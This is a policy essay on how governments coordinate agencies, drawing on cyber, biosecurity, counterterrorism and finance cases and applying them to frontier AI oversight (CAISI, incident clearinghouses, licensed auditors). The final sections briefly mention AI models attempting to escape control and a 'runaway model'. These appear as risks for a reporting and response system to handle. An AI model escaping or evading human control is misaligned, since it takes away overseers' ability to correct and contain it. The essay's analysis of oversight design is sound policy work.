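
Some coordination structures depend less than the White House pandemic office on one president's interest. Governments have mostly relied on six kinds:

- a merger, in which one head takes over the staff and budgets of several agencies;
- a lead agency with binding power, which gives the orders and is responsible for the result while others advise it;
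- a committee with a deadline and a decision rule, so that its members must decide by a set date and know what happens if they disagree;
- a shared centre, where staff from several agencies work on the same information but each agency keeps its own powers;
- a White House coordinator, who presses agencies to cooperate but usually has no legal authority over them;
- a single reporting channel, which gives everyone with a warning one place to send it.

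Most of these appear among the 12 mechanisms in GAO's *Managing for Results* (2012), which is based on 45 earlier audits and interviews with 13 specialists. A lead agency, in GAO's sense, is accountable for a joint effort but cannot necessarily overrule the other participants. The same limit applies to the eight practices GAO now recommends in *Government Performance Management* (2023), such as defining common outcomes, clarifying roles and including the relevant participants. They help identify faults in a committee, such as the absence of CISA from the Super Intelligence Force. But agencies could follow all eight and still have nobody able to stop the release of a dangerous model.

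### Making one agency listen to another

The legal side is the subject of Freeman and Rossi, who describe how Congress can oblige an agency to take account of another's views. From weakest to strongest, the agency:

- may consult the other, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may when it registers a pesticide;
- must consult, as agencies must before major actions that could endanger a protected species;
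- must publish the other's comments with its own reply, as EPA must when it writes pesticide rules and the agriculture or health department responds in time;
- must follow the other's recommendation unless that would conflict with its legal duties, and publish findings if it refuses, as FERC must when it licenses hydropower;
- cannot act without the other's consent, as the Interior Department cannot when it regulates coal-mining waste.

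The hydropower rule looks most useful for frontier AI. In June 2026 officials had the testing centre's results on Anthropic's models and apparently gave them little weight. Under a similar rule, the Commerce Department would have had to follow the testers' recommendation on the export ban or explain in writing why it could not. Part of the explanation might have to stay secret, but Congress and a court could still read it. A consent rule would be riskier because any agency could block action by doing nothing.

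Agencies can also sign agreements with one another, but courts can rarely enforce them. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009 the White House helped negotiate a replacement with different lead agencies, fixed timelines and a single set of records. The case shows how an agreement can fail, but Freeman and Rossi give no figures on whether permits came faster under the replacement, so it offers less evidence on how to repair one.

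Freeman and Rossi expect agreements to work best where agencies already want to cooperate, and think that serious conflict needs outside pressure, often from the White House. ACUS, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, based a formal recommendation on their work. The dispute between the intelligence agencies and Commerce over who should test models was a serious conflict, so a voluntary agreement would have been unlikely to work. But Freeman and Rossi also warn that presidents use coordination to shape policy to their own preferences, partly out of public view, so a White House coordinator can settle a dispute between agencies without improving the decision.

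### How the cyber and biosecurity reforms did

In the table, a gap counts as closed if some agency now has the power and the duty to deal with the danger. "Moved" means the reform created a similar problem somewhere else. The grades are judgements, and the last column gives the strength of the evidence behind each.

| Structure | Case | Gap | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Britain's NCSC, 2016 | No clear leader in a major cyberattack | Partly closed | Moderate: later audits, but no good data on breaches |
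| Lead agency with binding power | FERC and US grid standards, 2005 | Nobody could enforce the standards | Closed | Strong on enforcement, weak on attacks prevented |
| Lead agency with binding power | TSA's pipeline directives, 2021 | The lead agency did not use its power | Partly closed | Strong: the rules bind, but need regular renewal |
| Lead agency with binding power | HSE and British animal-disease laboratories, 2008 | Power and expertise in different bodies | Closed | Moderate: tougher enforcement, too few escapes to count |
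| Lead agency with binding power | Canada's pathogen licence, 2015 | Many laboratories outside federal control | Closed | Strong on coverage, weak on accidents prevented |
| Committee with a deadline | Team Telecom, 2020 | Nobody had to review old licences | Partly closed | Moderate: policy towards China changed too |
| Committee without a decision rule | US biodefence committee, 2018 | Nobody could shift money between departments | Unchanged | Moderate: one early audit |
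| Shared centre | Britain's joint government cyber centre, 2023 | Central teams worked separately | Moved | Weak: one audit, after a team changed department |
| White House coordinator | National Cyber Director, 2021 | No clear leader for cyber strategy | Partly closed | Moderate: repeated audits |
| White House coordinator | Pandemic office, 2022 | No lasting leader for preparedness | Unchanged | Strong: almost no staff since 2025 |
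| Single reporting channel | CIRCIA, 2022 | No common destination for incident reports | Unchanged so far | Strong: the rule is not yet in force |
| None | US laboratories without listed pathogens or federal money | No general licence or count | Unchanged | Strong |
| None | US phone networks after Salt Typhoon | No general security standard | Unchanged | Strong |

Lead agencies with binding power have the best record, but much of their success came from new law. Congress made grid standards enforceable, and the Canadian parliament extended licensing to laboratories that previously needed no licence. Either reform might have succeeded with the work divided differently among agencies.

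HSE and Team Telecom are fairer tests because the underlying law changed much less. At Pirbright, the British government moved inspection to specialists who did not buy the laboratory's research. In the telecom case, the US government gave an informal group a chair, a deadline and the task of reviewing existing licences. Enforcement became tougher in both cases. That is encouraging, but these are only two cases, and governments tend to reorganise when a scandal or a foreign rival has already made them keener to enforce the rules.

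### The shared centre that missed a bomber

The United States built its best-known shared centre, the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), after the attacks of September 2001. A 2004 law made it the main body for combining what the government knew about terrorism. On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian passenger, tried to blow up an airliner as it descended towards Detroit. The bomb caught fire but did not explode, and the crew restrained him.

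Five weeks earlier, Abdulmutallab's father had told American embassy officers in Nigeria that he feared his son had come under the influence of extremists and planned to go to Yemen. Intelligence agencies also had fragments of information about a plot by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and about a man who was probably Abdulmutallab, but no analyst connected them. Because his name was misspelled, the State Department at first thought he had no valid visa.

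The NCTC and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) were both responsible for making such connections. In its review, the White House (2010) called this redundancy intentional and found that it should have added a layer of protection. But analysts at both agencies were focused on attacks against Americans inside Yemen. Their errors were not independent, so the second team added much less protection than Landau's arithmetic would suggest.

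Investigators disagreed about the cause. The White House thought that agencies had largely overcome the old barriers to sharing information, and that no reorganisation was needed. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) found that "no one agency saw itself as being responsible" for tracking every terrorist threat, although Congress had created the NCTC for roughly that purpose. CBS News' *Failures in Christmas Attack Mirror 9/11* presented the committee's findings as a rebuttal of the administration.

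The committee listed 14 points of failure, 11 of which concerned a single agency. For example, an FBI analyst could not open relevant reports in the bureau's own systems because someone had set up her computer profile wrongly. This supports the White House's view that another reorganisation would have done little. But the CIA did not send out a key report until after the attack, so it is too strong to claim that poor information sharing played no part. Both investigations also had hindsight, whereas analysts before the attack had to find the useful reports among thousands of others.

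Both accounts agree that nobody followed the threat to the end. The White House wanted a process for tracking each serious lead and holding agencies accountable for it. A shared centre for frontier AI would need the same, with a named official responsible for every open warning. It would also need people assigned to look for dangers that get little attention. If all its analysts worked on hacking, they could overlook a model that was unusually good at biology.

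### Homeland Security before Katrina

Congress also responded to the 2001 attacks by merging agencies. More than forty agencies had some part in homeland security, and in 2003 a new Department of Homeland Security took over all or part of 22 of them. One was the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which had been independent and whose director had dealt directly with the president.

In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people along the Gulf coast. Federal help was slow and confused, and Freeman and Rossi list the response among recent events that drew criticism for poor coordination. The merger had put a cabinet secretary between FEMA and the president, and the department had moved some of FEMA's disaster preparedness work to other offices. In 2006 Congress returned much of that work to FEMA and made its head the president's principal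 adviser on emergencies.

That reversal suggests that legislators partly blamed the merger. It does not prove them right, since the levees also failed, the storm overwhelmed state and local government, and FEMA's director had little disaster experience before he joined the agency. The safer conclusion is that putting the agencies in one department did not make them work well together within two and a half years.

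Freeman and Rossi doubt that mergers achieve as much as their supporters promise. The new department still had disputes with other agencies over drug investigations, which GAO thought could lead to duplicated work and even endanger officers. Because the merger left out some agencies with a role, it created new boundaries between agencies as well as removing old ones. Freeman and Rossi make a similar point about banking, where a single regulator would turn a problem between agencies into one between its own divisions.

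### A council for financial stability

Before the 2008 financial crisis, each American financial regulator supervised certain kinds of firm, and none was responsible for guarding against the danger that one firm's collapse posed to the whole system. In 2010 Congress kept most of the regulators and put a committee above them, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can place a large company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if two-thirds of its voting members, including the chair, agree.

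This is a proper decision rule, and the council used it to designate four companies in 2013 and 2014, including the insurers AIG and MetLife. A court struck down MetLife's designation in 2016, and the council released the other three by the end of 2018. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that the council tightened its designation framework in 2023 and proposed a partial reversal in 2026. Congress closed the gap in the law, but whether the council uses its authority depends on who holds office.

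Mehta would copy part of this arrangement for AI. A developer whose failure or compromise could have consequences across the sector would become a "systemically important AI institution" and face stricter requirements. The idea has some appeal because it directs attention to a developer's whole operation, including models it uses only internally. But the financial council could assign companies to the Federal Reserve, an experienced supervisor with thousands of staff and the power to give orders. An American AI council would have no comparable supervisor for developers.

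### Agencies that did not list their powers

Any of the six structures works better if agencies know what the law allows them to do. A 2019 executive order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for AI, and the White House budget office later asked them to list their legal authority over it. The plans were due in May 2021, but in late 2022 Lawrence, Cui and Ho could find plans from only five of the 41 agencies that probably had to publish one (*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, 2023).

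The Transportation, Commerce and Homeland Security departments were among those with no published plan. The Energy Department published one but wrote "None" in every section. The health department listed 11 statutes it could use to regulate AI, directly or indirectly, and four planned regulatory actions. It had already done substantial work on an AI strategy, which suggests agencies could produce a useful list if they took the task seriously.

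The search covered only public documents. The budget office had not specified which agencies had to comply, and the researchers got no answer when they asked. Some of the 36 missing plans may therefore never have been due. But an agency unsure whether the duty applied to it could easily assume it did not, so the unclear order is a plausible cause of the poor result. Lawrence and colleagues also blame a shortage of staff, expertise and committed leaders.

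Compliance with a later order was higher. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) reports that 86% of large agencies had submitted the required compliance plans or written statements about AI use by October 2024. Comparing this with the earlier 12% somewhat overstates the improvement, because this group contained only large agencies and the new plans concerned their own use of AI. Listing their powers over private developers is harder and may bring agencies unwanted work. Still, the improvement suggests that agencies respond to a specific duty when senior officials press them. Repeating the 2019 exercise for frontier models, with a list of the agencies that must reply, would be an inexpensive way to find gaps before reorganizing agencies.

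### Putting CAISI into law

The most modest proposal for frontier AI is to give the Commerce Department's testing centre, which most proposals call by its old name, CAISI, a permanent legal basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would do this with $20 million a year. The House Science Committee amended it in late June 2026. Transformer reports that legislators wanted more money, but a House rule capped the amount. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have a broader $100 million draft, the Great American AI Act.

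Either measure would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre, and more money would let it test more models. Neither would close the gap between testing a model and acting on the result. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a compulsory test by CAISI before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) found that under this plan the centre could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. If the deadline were 30 days and a thorough test took six weeks, the developer could legally release every model before the centre finished testing it.

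The main objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it measures. A small centre needs the developers' help, because they understand their models best and employ many of the people who could test them. But the centre may end up measuring what developers find convenient. Khan suggests that government could build its own methods and staff, which would be slower and cost more than $20 million a year.

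Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published a different one, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. It would let the government block or reverse a release if a model failed its tests. One agency would then have both the test results and the power to act on them. That agency would also be a single point of failure, and if it were slow, mistaken or politically directed, it could keep a useful model off the market or approve a dangerous one. The unexplained export ban of June 2026 shows that this risk is realistic. Published reasons, a right of appeal and a second team testing the same models by other methods would reduce the risk.

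Shah (2018) also warns, in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, that coordination by statute can blur responsibility within the executive branch and insulate agencies from the president. After the White House removed CAISI's head in four days and stopped its publications, some insulation looks more like an advantage. Her point about responsibility is harder to dismiss, because if Congress requires several agencies to approve a decision on a model, each can blame the others for a bad one.

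The order in which Congress acts also matters. OpenAI's plan would replace state laws on frontier AI with federal rules. Khan points out that California's law is already in force, whereas nobody has agreed on how to measure some of the dangers the federal system is supposed to control. If Congress cancelled the state duties first, it would open a gap that no agency could fill until the new system worked. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement started.

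### A different department, or a new one

Commerce exists partly to promote American business, which can conflict with finding fault in American products. The Great American AI Act would leave this conflict in place, because it would take the centre out of NIST but keep it in Commerce. Some legislators have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, Defense or State Department, according to Transformer, and the AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of some of these options.

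The Energy Department has the strongest case on expertise because of its nuclear weapons laboratories. A move there would narrow the gap between civilian testers and classified knowledge. But the department has its own supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would be overseeing its partners. It also descends partly from the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress broke up in 1974 because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The Defense Department buys AI models and was still in court with Anthropic in autumn 2026. The State Department has diplomatic expertise but would have to acquire almost all the technical skill.

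Each move would replace Commerce's conflict of interest with another or bring a new shortage of expertise. A conflict of interest can weaken even an expert agency's oversight, as it did at Pirbright, where Defra knew about animal disease but was also the laboratory's main customer. None of the moves would by itself give the testers power over a release.

A separate department of AI could avoid the conflict if Congress gave it no duty to promote the industry. It could combine test results, incident reports and legal power, and legislators would know whom to blame. But it would need time to hire and organise, as Homeland Security did, and developers would release many models in the meantime. If it also took over regulating the uses of AI, it would have to learn about hospitals, banks and power grids from scratch or take staff from the regulators that already understand them.

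Biber (2012), a reply to Freeman and Rossi, describes the choice as one between lumping decisions together and splitting them up, both of which have drawbacks. For frontier AI, a sensible boundary would run between models and uses, much as it does in the EU. One agency would test models and decide on their release, and sector regulators would continue to regulate the products built on them. Cases that cross the boundary, like the faulty hospital scanner, would remain a problem. The agency would also still need the NSA's secrets and FERC's data, and Congress would not secure access to either just by creating a department.

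### Licensed outside auditors

The Great American AI Act would also have CAISI license private organisations to audit models. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. These audits would ease the shortage of public testers and produce more evidence, but they would close the gap in authority only if an agency could act on the auditors' findings.

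Auditors whom developers choose and pay have a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before 2008, when they gave high marks to mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. A licensing body could assign auditors itself, pay them from a common levy and withdraw the licences of careless auditors. But its staff would need to know enough to recognise a bad audit, so the government would still have to employ experts.

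Khan questions OpenAI's version, which also relies on private assessors, on more basic grounds. There are only about five frontier developers, and the profession meant to audit them does not yet exist. Government testers might be ready sooner and more independent. Her argument is strongest while the industry is this small. Outside auditors would be more useful for checking a company's internal controls, where accountants and security firms already have experience, than for judging whether a new model can design a pathogen.

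### One place for incident reports

Mehta mainly proposes a government clearinghouse for reports on models that developers use internally, which other rules mostly don't cover. Companies, independent researchers and government testers would send it evidence of dangerous abilities, stolen models, attempts to escape control and similar problems. Staff would sort the reports by severity and pass each to one of four groups, covering hacking, biology and chemistry, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would have agreed in advance on responses, such as isolating a network or withdrawing access.

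This would close the gap between receiving a warning and acting on it, at least in principle. In the American version, the export control bureau would receive the reports and CAISI would assess them. Mehta acknowledges that neither has a mandate to demand such reports, and suggests a voluntary pilot before a law. Developers might hesitate to volunteer bad news to the bureau because it shut off Anthropic's best models in June. A rule like CIRCIA's, which stops regulators from punishing companies on the basis of their reports alone, would help.

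A common channel is also a single point of failure. If the clearinghouse lost a third of its staff, as CISA has, reports could pile up while every other agency assumed someone was reading them. Automatically copying each serious report to a second agency would take little effort and give the government another chance to notice the problem. The copies would need to be restricted, because a list of unfixed weaknesses in frontier models would be worth stealing.

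Congress would have to define what companies must report. Khan compares the phrase "critical safety incident" in OpenAI's plan with CIRCIA, where the government had still not settled what counted as a reportable incident four years after Congress passed the law. Reporting deadlines are also contentious. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), advise against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The slides also present the information-sharing scheme of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and companies have an obvious interest in longer deadlines. The Medicare breach shows that waiting for a full account can do harm. A brief notice within days, followed by a detailed report, would meet both concerns.

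According to the same slides, a duty to report is no substitute for the ability to respond. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes preparing the response through a public registry. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for given scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Officials could then compare the plans and spot a volunteer's dilemma before it did any harm, for instance if the energy regulator and the security service were each relying on the other to deal with a runaway model. But the agencies that ignored the 2019 order could ignore this duty too, or write "None" in every section, so the registry would need someone with the authority to send a plan back and the means to test it in an exercise.
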